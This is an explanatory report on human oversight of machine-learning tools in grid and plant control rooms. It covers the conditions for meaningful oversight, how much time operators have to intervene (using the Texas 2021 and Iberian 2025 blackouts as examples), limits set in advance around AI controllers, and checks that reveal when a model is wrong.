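# Human oversight of AI in energy infrastructure: what operators must understand and be able to stop

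## What AI does in energy systems and who oversees it

Human oversight of AI in energy infrastructure means that operators on shift, and the staff who support them, supervise the machine-learning software that helps run power grids, power plants and fleets of batteries. The software forecasts demand and wind, recommends actions and, in some trials, sends commands to equipment on its own. Companies and regulators usually respond to the risks of this software by saying that a human operator stays in charge. How far that assurance can be relied on depends on what the software does, where the operator sits, and what the operator can see and change from there.

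Most of the AI covered in this report is machine learning, which means programs that derive their rules from past data instead of following rules an engineer wrote. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, are the best-known kind, but the models used on the grid are mostly smaller and older, such as decision trees and small neural networks that predict a number.

### The grid control room

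A grid stores almost no energy in its wires, so generation has to match consumption from second to second. A mismatch moves the frequency of the alternating current away from its normal value, 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe, and a large deviation causes generators to disconnect. Lines and transformers also have limits, because current heats them and a hot line sags. Operators in a grid control room keep frequency and current within safe limits by telling power plants to raise or lower output, approving or postponing maintenance, and switching lines in and out of service. As a last resort, they order load shedding, which cuts off some customers to keep the rest supplied.

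The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90% of the Texas load, with some 1,250 generating units and more than 27 million customers, according to its 2025 review, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*.

Operators see the grid through an energy management system, a suite of programs in the control room. Its lowest layer, SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), collects readings from substations every few seconds and carries commands back, for instance to open a circuit breaker. Readings arrive late, contain errors or go missing. The state estimator turns them into one consistent picture. Write z_i for reading i, x for the unknown voltages at every node of the network, and h_i(x) for the value that reading i would have, by the laws of circuits, if x were true. The estimator searches for the x that makes this sum as small as possible:

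J(x) = Σ_i (z_i − h_i(x))² / σ_i²

Here σ_i is the typical error of instrument i, so more accurate meters get more weight. A reading that is inconsistent with all the others leaves a large gap between z_i and h_i(x), and the software flags it as suspect. The method depends on a correct map of which breakers are open. If the map is wrong, the method can produce a plausible but false estimate or fail to produce one.

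All later steps depend on this estimate. Contingency analysis simulates the loss of each important line or generator in turn and lists the losses that would overload other equipment. Security-constrained economic dispatch then picks the cheapest mix of generation that stays within the limits; in Texas it does so about every five minutes. Another controller adjusts selected plants every few seconds to hold the frequency. Closed-loop control, in which software sends commands without a person approving each one, is therefore not new to control rooms. But these older controllers follow equations that engineers wrote and can inspect, while a machine-learning model's rules are encoded in numbers fitted to past data.

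Protection systems are separate from the systems described above. A relay measures current and voltage at one piece of equipment and opens a breaker when a reading crosses a limit, usually within a fraction of a second and without an operator. This protects the equipment but does not always preserve the supply. When a relay disconnects an overloaded line, the power shifts to neighbouring lines and may overload them too, so a blackout can spread even when every relay works correctly. A company therefore cannot rely on relays in place of someone who notices a bad command.

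### The plant control room and the people behind both

A plant operator runs a single site. The plant's control system uses many automatic loops to hold steam pressure, temperature and turbine speed at set values, and separate trip systems shut the machinery down when a reading goes dangerously past a limit or a sensor detects a fault. The operator receives an output target from the grid side, changes settings, starts and stops equipment, answers alarms, and can send a colleague to look at a valve. A grid operator usually cannot send someone to look, and monitors a substation two hundred miles away through its readings.

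Several kinds of organisation share the work of running the US grid. *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (NLR, 2025), a set of slides from a national laboratory, shows them together in a diagram. Reliability coordinators watch a wide region and can give orders to the rest. Balancing authorities match generation to demand, transmission operators run the high-voltage lines, generator operators run the plants, and distribution providers deliver power to customers. One organisation may hold several of these roles. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, staffs its control centre with dispatchers, shift supervisors, reliability engineers and meteorologists, according to *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024).

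Accounts of human oversight rarely mention two other groups, support engineers and vendors. Support engineers maintain the energy management system and its models, and restart programs that fail. Vendors build and update the software, and often know best how it behaves. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of oversight. Real-time oversight means watching individual outputs and halting, changing or overriding them before harm occurs. Systemic oversight reviews the accumulated record over days or weeks and leads to retraining or redesign. Compliance oversight enforces rules and contracts. In energy, the operator does the first, the support engineer and the vendor do most of the second, and a compliance department does the third.

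The distinction matters because a company can truthfully claim that people oversee its AI when those people are engineers who read an error report once a month. Their work is necessary. In spring 2020, for example, weekday peak demand in PJM's area fell by 10.4% on average during the pandemic, and Walter and colleagues cite this as the kind of shift that leaves a model with outdated assumptions. Engineers can retrain the model afterwards, but only the operator can respond to a wrong forecast on the day it applies.

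### Forecasts, recommendations and closed-loop control

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grid, distinguished three modes of use in its November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations: decision support, co-pilot and active control. Decision support gives the operator information, such as a forecast, and the operator decides how to use it. A co-pilot is an advisory system that proposes a particular action, which the operator approves or carries out. Active control is closed-loop control, in which the AI itself acts.

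ERCOT's battery forecast is an example of decision support, because it shows operators a curve on a screen and does not control equipment. A battery that has run down by early evening cannot help when the sun sets and demand peaks, so the control room needs to know how much charge the batteries will hold. ERCOT built a tool that predicts the state of charge of every battery and of the whole system. It forecasts two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps, and it updates every hour. The tool averages forecasts from seven machine-learning models, and a separate neural network supplies another forecast for some extreme weather conditions.

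If a dispatch program takes in forecasts automatically, a forecast can change which power plants run without anyone approving the change. ERCOT found that most pricing anomalies in its real-time market came from erroneous input data to the dispatch program, and that some problems could stay undetected for more than six months. Those errors came from various sources, and ERCOT does not attribute them to AI, but they show that bad input can go unnoticed for a long time in an automated process, even one with people at the end of it.

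PJM provides a well-documented case of a tool that recommends actions to operators. In 2022 a derecho, a long-lived windstorm, struck the area of the utility American Electric Power, and PJM ordered load shedding in advance because the risk of cascading outages had grown too high. Its tools and procedures suited the usual problem of one possible failure and one overloaded element, but the storm had produced 16 transmission outages, 10 contingencies and several constraints at once. PJM researchers later developed a method that calculates how much load to cut to relieve all the constraints together and uses a clustering algorithm to generate alternative sets of local feeders to disconnect. The method passed its tests, but Walter and colleagues report that participants in an internal discussion concluded that, if PJM adopted it, an operator would still have to verify the plan before sending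 it to a utility. GridOptions, a tool of the grid company TenneT, also makes recommendations, in its case for switching actions.

Examples of closed-loop AI are harder to find. The nearest is Karman, which the trade news site Utility Dive reported on in 2025. Karman is a software platform from Utilidata that runs on a chip inside smart meters, and the company says it reads raw electrical data 32,000 times a second. In a demonstration that Utilidata studied with the University of Michigan, the software reacted to such data, and the study found that utilities could quickly steady the voltage swings that electric-car charging causes. Nobody could approve adjustments one by one at anything near that pace. However, these claims come largely from the vendor, and they concern voltage on local circuits, where a mistake affects far fewer people than a wrong command to a high-voltage line.

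### What runs today and what is still a trial

Forecasting is the most established daily use of AI in energy systems. Besides its battery tool, ERCOT has a related tool that predicts the demand of large flexible loads, which are consumers that can cut back when prices rise. The forecasting company Amperon has applied machine learning to weather, demand and prices since 2018, its chief executive told Utility Dive. The South Carolina utility Santee Cooper is working with Google to move towards AI-driven forecasting, according to *AI in the Power Sector*, a collection of Utility Dive news reports. The collection also covers a New York audit that cited utilities' "growing dependency" on AI as a risk.

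There is less evidence of AI use beyond forecasting, and company documents can be unclear about what is already in use. ERCOT's review first presents market anomaly detection as deployed, but then describes the tool as under development, with a rule-based check still used instead. The potential uses it lists include using language models for real-time decision support and machine learning to speed up power flow optimisation. ERCOT calls its assessment of the listed applications preliminary, and says one reason for slow adoption is that experts hesitate to trust models whose workings they cannot follow.

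PJM's experience in 2024 was less encouraging, mostly for reasons other than accuracy. One model forecast power exchanges with certain neighbouring grids exceptionally well, but PJM dropped it because no staff were available to evaluate and maintain it. A system that flagged unusual bids in a financial market failed partly because nobody had decided what to do when it flagged one. Another project showed disturbances in demand as a storm crossed the region, but it also gave no guidance on how to respond. PJM also tried to automate reading outage tickets to learn when new equipment would go live, but left that judgement to people because preparing the text proved too complex. Walter and colleagues chose which projects to report, so these may not be representative of the industry. Still, a company without the staff to maintain a forecasting model is unlikely to have the staff to oversee an AI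 controller.

Other grid companies were at a similar stage that year. ISON's *AI in Power Systems* (2024), a brief from a network of system operators, describes chatbots that help staff with policies and desk procedures, while work on automated decision support was still limited to scoping research.

The AI projects announced in 2026 mostly involve testing and development rather than deployment. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* reports that the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services are testing tools for grid operators in the laboratory's own operating centre. These tools combine pattern recognition with explicit knowledge of physics, partly because language models on their own produce false statements. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) describes the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which funds further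 tools for real-time operator support. ERCOT is also working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for connecting new plants and loads, according to *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026). Because this is planning work, engineers have far longer to catch a mistake than operators do.

The utility PG&E uses generative AI software from the company Atomic Canyon at its Diablo Canyon nuclear station, Utility Dive reported. On the use of AI in plant control itself, the available views come mainly from suppliers. Mark Robens of Siemens Energy argues in Larson's article *Trusted Control Is the Foundation for AI in Power Generation* (2026) that AI in plants depends on trusted control, cybersecurity and connected operational data. He is describing what adoption requires, and Siemens Energy sells some of it, including plant control systems.

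ERCOT lists no closed-loop AI among its current uses, and PJM describes none in its account of its experiments. It seems that grid companies use AI in production mainly to make predictions and are testing it to make recommendations. These documents don't support a firm conclusion about the owners of plants and batteries, because those firms run their own software and have less reason to publish what it does.

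### When oversight is meaningful and when it is nominal

Marc Spieler of the chip maker Nvidia told Utility Dive that humans will remain in the loop for now. That could describe a dispatcher who checks each recommendation against an independent study, or one who clicks "accept" forty times a shift without checking. Oversight is meaningful when a person can notice, understand and correct a wrong action by the AI before it does harm. It is nominal when it exists on paper but the person cannot change the outcome, or in practice does not.

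In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) define a person's oversight as effective if and only if four conditions all hold. They treat "meaningful" as a synonym for "effective".

The first is causal power, which means the person can make a sufficient difference to the system or its effects. An operator needs a control that blocks or reverses the AI's action, the authority to use it, and enough time for it to take effect. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work.

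Epistemic access means knowing enough about a situation to make a decision about it. An operator needs to know what the AI is doing, what state the grid is in, which interventions are available and what each would do. The operator also needs to know, for instance, if a neural network's training data included no ice storms, but does not need to follow the arithmetic inside the network.

Self-control means that the person can choose any available course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion can remove this ability, and so can a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Meeting this condition therefore depends as much on shift length and workload as on character.

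Finally, fitting intentions means that the person wants to reduce the risk, with due regard to other interests. Conflicting duties undermine this more often than ill will, which is rare. An operator may be responsible for both catching the AI's errors and keeping costs down, for example, and the cheaper recommendation may be the wrong one.

A made-up case shows how the conditions work together. Line B carries 520 megawatts against a limit of 500. An advisory system recommends opening line L, which carries 200 megawatts. When a line opens, its power moves to other paths, and in the usual linear approximation the new flow on any other line k is

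F_k(new) = F_k + d_k × F_L

where F_L is the flow on line L beforehand and d_k is the share of it that line k picks up, which can be negative. For line B the share is −0.3, so its flow falls to 460 megawatts and the overload disappears. For line C the share is +0.6. Its flow rises from 300 to 420 megawatts, under its usual limit of 450, and the recommendation looks sound. That morning, however, a crew found a damaged fitting on line C, and engineers cut its limit to 380. Nobody entered the new limit in the data that the AI uses.

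An operator who meets all four conditions sees the predicted 420 megawatts, knows about the damaged fitting, confirms the problem with a study in the energy management system, rejects the recommendation and lowers a power plant's output instead. The following cases remove one condition at a time.

Without causal power, the operator sees the error and presses "reject", but the button only records a comment. The company has set the nominally advisory tool to carry out switching actions by default, so it runs as a closed-loop system. Without epistemic access, the button works, but the operator has no reason to press it because the screen shows the relief on line B and leaves out the limit assumed for line C. Without self-control, an operator who is ten hours into a shift and handling two telephone calls looks at the right figure but does not take it in. Without fitting intentions, the operator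 does take it in, but the company rates its staff on how often they accept the tool's advice and requires a written report for each rejection, so the operator accepts and hopes that the margin on line C is generous. Sterz and colleagues foresee that a duty to explain each override can discourage people from overriding at all.

Line C ends up 40 megawatts over its true limit every time. An auditor would pass all four control rooms if the audit checked only that a trained operator was on duty, with the recommendation on screen and a button to refuse it.

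The four conditions are matters of degree, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough in a given setting. The conditions also describe individuals, while a control room is a team in which one person may know about the damaged fitting and another may have the authority to switch. Gaube and colleagues allow oversight to be distributed across people and organisations, and they judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. The two tests can give different results, since an operator who meets the four conditions may still misjudge, and a grid may go a year without an incident under someone who approves everything. Large failures are rare, so a company that waits for results will learn slowly, but it can check the four conditions before it switches the system on.

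They also bear on blame. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one. The experiment measured what people felt and is not direct evidence of how well they would have performed. Its finding is consistent with Sterz and colleagues' argument that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. By that standard, the operator with the dead button is not responsible for the overload on line C, even if the company's procedures name the operator as the final safeguard.

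## How much time a person has to intervene

An operator with full authority and a working stop button still cannot intervene in time if a wrong command causes harm within three seconds. Some disturbances spread through a grid faster than anyone can read a screen, while others take hours to develop. This speed determines which AI actions a person can review one by one.

An operator can approve an action beforehand only if the grid can wait for it, and can correct one afterwards only by reversing it before it does harm. The table gives orders of magnitude for the time available.

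| Process | Time available | Can a person review each action? |
|---|---|---|
| Protection: a relay disconnects faulty equipment | Milliseconds | No. Engineers choose the settings beforehand. |
| Frequency after the sudden loss of a large plant | Seconds | No. Automatic reserves respond first, and operators replace them afterwards. |
| Voltage | Seconds to minutes | Only while it drifts slowly. |
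| Overloaded line | Minutes | Usually, if a remedy is ready. |
| Redispatch (changing which plants run and how much they produce) and day-ahead planning | Hours | Yes, with time for a second opinion. |

### How fast frequency falls

When a large power plant disconnects, the remaining generators cover the shortfall for a moment out of the energy in their spinning rotors. The rotors slow down and the frequency falls with them. The initial rate is

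df/dt = ΔP · f₀ / (2 · H · S)

Here df/dt is the rate of change of frequency, in hertz per second. ΔP is generation minus consumption just after the loss, in megawatts, so it is negative when power is missing. f₀ is the normal frequency. S is the combined rating of the generators that spin in step with the grid, in megavolt-amperes, which can be treated as megawatts here. H, the inertia constant, is the energy in the rotors at normal speed divided by S, and is measured in seconds. If H = 4, the rotors hold as much energy as the generators produce in four seconds at full output. The 2 appears because a rotor's energy grows with the square of its speed, so a 1% drop in speed releases about 2% of the energy.

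Suppose a 30,000-megawatt system at 50 hertz, with H = 4 seconds, loses 1,500 megawatts:

df/dt = (−1,500 × 50) / (2 × 4 × 30,000) ≈ −0.31 hertz per second

If nothing responds, the frequency reaches 49 hertz after about 3.2 seconds.

On a real grid, generators raise their output automatically within seconds, and in Texas some large consumers disconnect automatically at 59.7 hertz. If the frequency falls to 59.3 hertz, relays start cutting off other customers, beginning with 5% of the load. These responses slow the fall in frequency without any action by an operator.

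More inertia gives a person only a little more time. Red Eléctrica (2025), which runs Spain's high-voltage grid, reports that the country's inertia just before its 2025 blackout was above the 2 seconds recommended by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid companies. At exactly 2 seconds, the system in the example would reach 49 hertz in 1.6 seconds. For the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), an investigation by the federal energy regulator and the reliability corporation, gives the critical level of stored rotor energy (H × S) as 94 gigawatt-seconds. ERCOT keeps at least 2,300 megawatts in reserve to cover losing a nuclear unit and the next largest unit together. By the formula, losing that much at the critical level would take the frequency from 60 to 59.3 hertz in about one second. At 254 gigawatt-seconds, the lowest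 level during the 2021 emergency, the same drop would take 2.6 seconds.

### How long a person needs

To intervene, an operator has to notice that something is wrong, diagnose it, decide what to do, and carry out the decision. Oversight of an individual action works only if there is enough time for all four steps and for the remedy to take effect.

An operator might need 10 seconds to notice an alarm, 60 to find out what is wrong, 30 to choose a remedy and 30 to carry it out. These figures are invented, and they are optimistic for an unexpected problem. They total 130 seconds, about forty times the 3.2 seconds in the example. By the same formula, an operator with no automatic help would have 130 seconds before the frequency reached 49 hertz only if the error were no larger than about 37 megawatts on a 30,000-megawatt grid. If the error is larger, automatic reserves have to hold the frequency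 while the operator responds.

Diagnosis can take much longer than a minute. EPRI, a non-profit research institute for the electricity sector, explains in its *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) that control rooms typically repeat their contingency analysis only every five, ten or fifteen minutes. If operators make several changes between two runs, the grid may be at risk without their knowing. They therefore usually pause between switching actions to see what each one did, which takes more time.

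Operators can have enough time for all four steps when the flow of power exceeds a transfer limit. On the afternoon of 16 February 2021, two large generators failed in the southern area of MISO, a grid operator in the central United States, and the flow into that area exceeded its agreed limit of 3,000 megawatts. The flow dropped back for a while, and at 5:50 p.m. MISO asked the neighbouring grid operators to allow 3,700 megawatts. They studied the request and refused at 6:10. The flow exceeded the limit again at 6:20, MISO ordered 700 megawatts of load shedding at 6:40, and by 7:00 the flow was back below the limit. In those seventy minutes, operators could also have checked an AI's recommendation against a separate study. They had less time that morning. At 6:00 a.m., MISO declared an emergency over the possible loss of an important line, and it lost the line ten minutes later.

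### Texas, February 2021: minutes to act

Frequency can also fall slowly enough for people to act. In February 2021, extreme cold disabled power plants across Texas, mainly by freezing equipment and disrupting gas supplies. AI did not cause the emergency. FERC and NERC reconstructed the night of 15 February almost minute by minute.

ERCOT's procedures define each stage of an emergency mainly by how much reserve can respond quickly to a fall in frequency. This reserve dropped below 3,000 megawatts at 11:32 p.m. on the 14th. Operators declared the first emergency level at 12:15 a.m., when the reserve was below 2,300 megawatts, and the third at 1:20 a.m., when it was below 1,430. They then told the transmission companies to cut 1,000 megawatts of customer demand. Six minutes later the frequency was back at 60 hertz.

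But between 1:44 and 1:49, five more generators totaling 1,712 megawatts tripped or ran down to zero, and the frequency fell from 59.817 to 59.504 hertz. This drop of 0.31 hertz took five minutes, compared with one second in the worked example. The Texas plants failed one after another, so the shortfall grew in steps, and operators could offset part of it by cutting more load.

At 1:51 the frequency fell below 59.4 hertz, which started a nine-minute timer in the protective relays of many generators. If the timer had run out, about 17,000 megawatts of generation would have disconnected, and the entire ERCOT grid might have gone dark. Operators had ordered another 1,000 megawatts of load shedding at 1:45 and 3,000 at 1:50, and they ordered 3,500 more at 1:55. The frequency reached a low of 59.304 hertz and rose above 59.4 again after 4 minutes and 23 seconds, just under half the time allowed.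 A final order at 2:00 brought the total to 10,500 megawatts, and two minutes later the frequency passed 60 hertz.

The operators could work this fast because they had largely completed three of the four steps before the crisis peaked. They had watched the reserve shrink for two hours, the cause was clear, and the procedures specified what to do at each reserve level. Only execution remained, which took minutes because ERCOT has to order other companies to open the breakers. Operators would probably be less prepared for a wrong command from an AI. They might have the same nine minutes but would need some of them to find out that the AI was the cause.

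Load shedding saved the grid, with ERCOT's orders peaking at 20,000 megawatts that evening. But over the whole event, more than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power and at least 210 died, most of them in connection with the outages. The cuts also hit gas wells and processing plants that supplied power stations, which made the shortage worse. Most of the gas facilities investigators surveyed were missing from the lists of critical customers that companies exempt from load shedding. An operator who orders 3,000 megawatts off at 1:50 a.m. has no time to check for omissions, so they had to be caught when the companies drew up the lists.

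### Spain and Portugal, April 2025: 24 seconds

The grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the investigating panel found a combination of factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and power plants disconnecting one after another. AI did not cause this blackout either.

Operators must keep voltage within a set range, which in Spain is 375 to 435 kilovolts on 400-kilovolt lines. They do this largely by controlling reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating-current grid that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, so voltage tends to rise when less power flows through them. Spanish operators manually connect and disconnect shunt reactors, large coils that lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power.

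Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) records what its control room did in the half hour before the collapse.

| Time | State of the grid | Operators' actions |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | Power and voltage swing for almost five minutes; voltage dips to 375 kilovolts in places | Connect more lines, cut exports to France by 800 megawatts, disconnect reactors to raise the voltage |
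| 12:16 | The swings return | Disconnect more reactors |
| 12:19 | A slower oscillation appears, of a kind typical of the European grid | Connect more lines, cut exports to France to 1,000 megawatts and to Portugal from 2,545 to 2,000 |
| 12:22 | Voltage starts to rise across Spain | Begin reconnecting reactors, then call for a gas plant that needs 90 minutes to start |
| 12:30 | Voltage is within limits and still rising | Continue the change in exports |

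These measures damped the oscillations, but they also raised the voltage because less power flowed through more lines. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of briefing slides, adds that at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in service. Manual switching was too slow for operators to connect the rest in time.

At 12:32:57 a transformer at a generation site tripped, and Spain lost 355 megawatts in the province of Granada. Plants that disconnect also stop absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and pushed other plants past their limits. Another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 megawatts in five provinces one second later. By 12:33:19 the frequency was falling, and at 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first loss, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco opened. According to the Spanish government's *Non-confidential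 version of the report of the committee* (2025), the final collapse to zero took twelve seconds, from 12:33:18 to 12:33:30.

Automatic load shedding operated in both countries but could not stop the collapse, which began with excessive voltage. Load shedding is meant to correct a shortage of generation, and EPRI warns that it can sometimes make high voltage worse.

The parties disagree about when operators last had a good opportunity to intervene. Red Eléctrica maintains that no one could have predicted the blackout from conditions at noon, and attributes the unstable voltage largely to power plants that did not regulate it as the rules required. According to EPRI's review, which the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, there were earlier warning signs. High voltage had disconnected some large consumers' equipment around 10:30, but the operators did not switch to a more cautious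 way of running the grid. They carried out more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning. In one ten-minute period, they took 17 reactors out of service, put five lines back in and changed the voltage settings of a direct-current link twice. EPRI could not establish which analysis tools the control room had, but software that runs every ten minutes could not have kept up with these changes.

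Both accounts come from organisations with a stake in the outcome, Red Eléctrica as the grid operator and EPRI through its clients. ENTSO-E also dates the first significant voltage variations to 10:30, which supports part of EPRI's chronology. If EPRI is right, people had about two hours to make the grid safer, and that chance had passed well before the final 24 seconds.

The time a person has to intervene is roughly the distance to the danger point divided by the speed at which the system is approaching it. A company can choose how much distance to keep, though physics sets the speed. On the morning of the Iberian blackout, the voltage at some Spanish substations rose by about 30 kilovolts between 11:04 and 11:09, or 6 kilovolts a minute. Portugal's upper limit was 420 kilovolts and Spain's was 435. At that speed, an operator who has to act at 420 has two and a half more minutes than one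 who may wait until 435. ENTSO-E lists the small gap between Spain's limit and the voltage at which plants disconnect among the causes of the blackout.

### Oversight by limits set in advance

An AI system that controls voltage or frequency would act within seconds, too fast for anyone to approve or correct each command. People can still decide beforehand how large a change the AI may make, which settings it uses and whether to switch it on.

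Suppose an AI controls a 1,000-megawatt battery on the grid from the worked example. A faulty command that switches the battery from full discharge to full charge would remove 2,000 megawatts from the grid, and without any response the frequency would fall to 49 hertz in 2.4 seconds. Engineers could install a simple, separate controller that limits the change in the battery's output to 100 megawatts in any minute. The worst single step would then lower the frequency by 0.02 hertz per second, taking 48 seconds to reach 49 hertz without any response. Ordinary automatic reserves can cover a loss of that size, which gives the operator time to notice that the battery is moving the wrong way and switch off the AI.

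The limit moves part of the work to the engineers who choose it, who can spend weeks on simulations and ask colleagues to check them. The operator on shift decides whether the AI is suited to the day's conditions. If a fast AI controller had been in service in Spain, the oscillation at 12:03 would have been a reason to take it out of service, provided a fallback could do its job.

Requiring a person to approve every step can be dangerous. At 12:32, Spain's operators still had shunt reactors they could connect, but manual switching was too slow. EPRI says that automatic switching of such equipment is effective but not widely used in Spain, and that repeated manual switching is an ineffective way to handle fast changes. Neither EPRI nor ENTSO-E claims that automatic switching alone would have prevented the blackout. Automatic switching also doesn't require AI, since a fixed rule could connect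 a reactor when the voltage rises above a certain level.

Critics can fairly object that setting limits in advance is no longer oversight, because an engineer who sets a limit in March does not see the wrong command in August and cannot correct it. Power companies can reply that they have long governed protection relays this way. Engineers choose the threshold and delay for disconnecting a line and test the relay against them, but nobody approves each disconnection. FERC and NERC describe the same division of work for load shedding, where operators usually handle slow declines in frequency or voltage and relays handle fast ones.

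The comparison holds only in part, because a relay follows a fixed, known rule. The generator relays in Texas had a threshold of 59.4 hertz and a delay of nine minutes, so anyone who knew those two numbers could tell how much time was left. A machine-learning model cannot be summarized this way, because its output depends on many inputs at once, retraining can change it, and tests cover only some of the situations it will meet. The relay example therefore supports putting a fixed limit around the model, such as the 100 megawatts a minute, but not trusting what the model does within that limit. For example, the limit will not stop the battery from charging at a permitted rate when the grid needs it to discharge.

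Fixed rules can also be wrong. ENTSO-E's panel found that many protection settings in Spain departed from the requirements or did not suit the system's needs. A company that relies on limits has to check that the installed settings match the approved ones, and review the settings when the grid changes.

Limits set in advance can provide meaningful oversight if the engineers know the worst outcome the limits allow, and if the operator can notice it and step in before it does harm. For the battery, the engineers control how large each step can be, and the operator controls whether the AI stays on. Nobody reviews the individual commands, so if the company claims that its operator does, that part of its oversight is nominal.

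## How operators find out that the AI is wrong

An operator needs a reason to switch off an AI. Some errors are obvious, such as a forecast of negative demand. Others look like correct output, and the operator can find them only through a separate check. Each kind of check catches only some errors.

### Checks on the inputs

A plausibility check tests each reading before the model uses it. It can reject a value outside the physically possible range, a jump too large for the time between two readings, or a value that has stayed the same for an hour when the real quantity always fluctuates. Such checks catch broken sensors, lost connections and typing errors.

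Plausibility checks often miss slow drift. Suppose a meter's error grows by 0.5% a week, and the software rejects any jump of more than 5% between readings. No single reading fails the test, but after twenty weeks the meter is about 10% off. For electrical measurements, the state estimator can flag such a meter. Plausibility checks also miss a wrong value that looks normal, such as the outdated limit for line C in the earlier example.

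A model's forecasts can be wrong even when its inputs are accurate if customers' behaviour changes, as it did in spring 2020. Engineers detect this by comparing forecasts with what actually happened, which takes days or weeks and only works after some forecasts have been wrong.

### Warnings outside the operating envelope

A model's operating envelope is the range of inputs and conditions for which engineers have tested it and allow its use. Software can warn the operator when conditions leave that range. It should check inputs in combination as well as separately, because two values that are ordinary on their own may never have occurred together in the model's training or testing.

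Take a model that uses temperature and demand. Write u and v for how far each lies from its average, in standard deviations (the usual size of a deviation), and ρ for the correlation between them. A common measure of how unusual the pair is, the squared Mahalanobis distance, is

d² = (u² − 2ρuv + v²) / (1 − ρ²)

In a hot region in summer, demand rises with temperature, so ρ might be 0.9. On a hot afternoon with high demand, u and v are both 1.5 and d² is about 2.4. If demand is unusually low on an equally hot afternoon, v is −1.5 and d² is 45. A local blackout or a failed meter might explain the low demand. If ordinary conditions follow a bell-curve distribution, d² exceeds 9.2 only about 1% of the time, so a company could set the warning there.

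This check catches unfamiliar situations if the unfamiliar part is among the AI's inputs. It could not have caught the damaged fitting on line C, because the AI received no data about it. It also misses errors in familiar conditions, and it gives a false warning whenever the AI handles an unfamiliar situation correctly.

### Confidence estimates

Many models attach a confidence to each output, such as a 90% probability that demand will stay below a certain level. Engineers call a model calibrated if its outputs with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten. A calibrated model helps the operator decide which outputs to check first.

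But calibration is an average, so a well-calibrated model can still be confidently wrong in a rare situation. Suppose a model gives 10,000 recommendations at 99% confidence and 9,900 are right, which makes it perfectly calibrated at that level. If all 100 errors occurred among 150 recommendations made during ice storms, the model was wrong two times out of three in those storms while still reporting 99% confidence.

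Another way to estimate confidence is to run several models and measure how much their forecasts differ. ERCOT's battery tool already averages seven models, so a wide spread between their forecasts could be a warning. The spread would not help if all seven had been trained on the same mild winters, because they could then produce the same wrong forecast.

People who know the grid can sometimes predict a model's behaviour better than the model's own confidence score can. *An Electric Grid That Thinks Ahead* (2024), an article from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes a test of an algorithm trained on data from the eastern North American grid. The algorithm's confidence score was 85%. Researchers then asked experts to assess the data, and on average the experts' scores predicted model behaviour that the algorithm's own score could not. The article does not report how large the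 improvement was, and experts in a study have more time to score a model than an operator on shift.

### Comparison with a physics-based calculation

Before an operator carries out a switching recommendation, separate software can calculate the resulting flow on each line from the laws of circuits and compare it with the line's limit. Because the result does not depend on how the AI reached its recommendation, this is the best of these checks against errors the AI makes with confidence, including those in situations absent from its training data.

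Checking the AI against a separate calculation does not catch every error. Physics does not determine tomorrow's demand, so operators can only compare a demand forecast with other forecasts and, later, with actual demand. A calculation that uses the same database as the AI will also repeat any error in that database. If the database still listed the outdated 450-megawatt limit for line C, both would calculate a flow of 420 megawatts and approve the action.

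### The operator's own picture

Operators also have a mental picture of the grid, built from experience, the shift handover, the weather and phone calls. It can include information not recorded in any database, such as a crew's report of a damaged fitting. An operator with a good mental picture may distrust a recommendation before they can say why.

In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) at the French grid company RTE describe how this ability can fail. Experienced operators handle most situations quickly and by intuition, which can make them overconfident and lead them to overlook unusual information. People also pay more attention to evidence that confirms what they already believe. The researchers add that watching everything on dozens of screens no longer works as grids become more complex. An operator who relies mostly on those screens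 will also misjudge the state of the grid whenever the screens are wrong.

### August 2003: the alarms stop

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit parts of the United States and Canada where about 50 million people lived. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces its start to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy did not notice that its alarm software had stopped working. That software was not AI, but an AI tool can also stop working without operators noticing.

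Shortly after 14:14, the alarm software stalled while processing an alarm. New data piled up, and no further alarms reached the screens or the printed log. The rest of the energy management system mostly kept collecting correct readings, so operators could still have found out which lines were in service by searching the displays one by one. But they had no reason to search, because the system had no alarm for a failure of the alarm software.

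| Time | Grid and computers | What people at FirstEnergy knew |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | Last valid alarm | Nobody notices that alarms have stopped |
| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line touches a tree, disconnects and reconnects | The neighbouring utility AEP calls at 14:32 to ask about it; operators have seen nothing |
| 14:41 | The main server fails, and the stalled software moves to the backup | Computer support staff get an automatic page |
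| 14:54 | The backup server fails | Support staff get another page but do not tell the operators |
| 15:05:41 | The Harding–Chamberlin line disconnects | No alarm |
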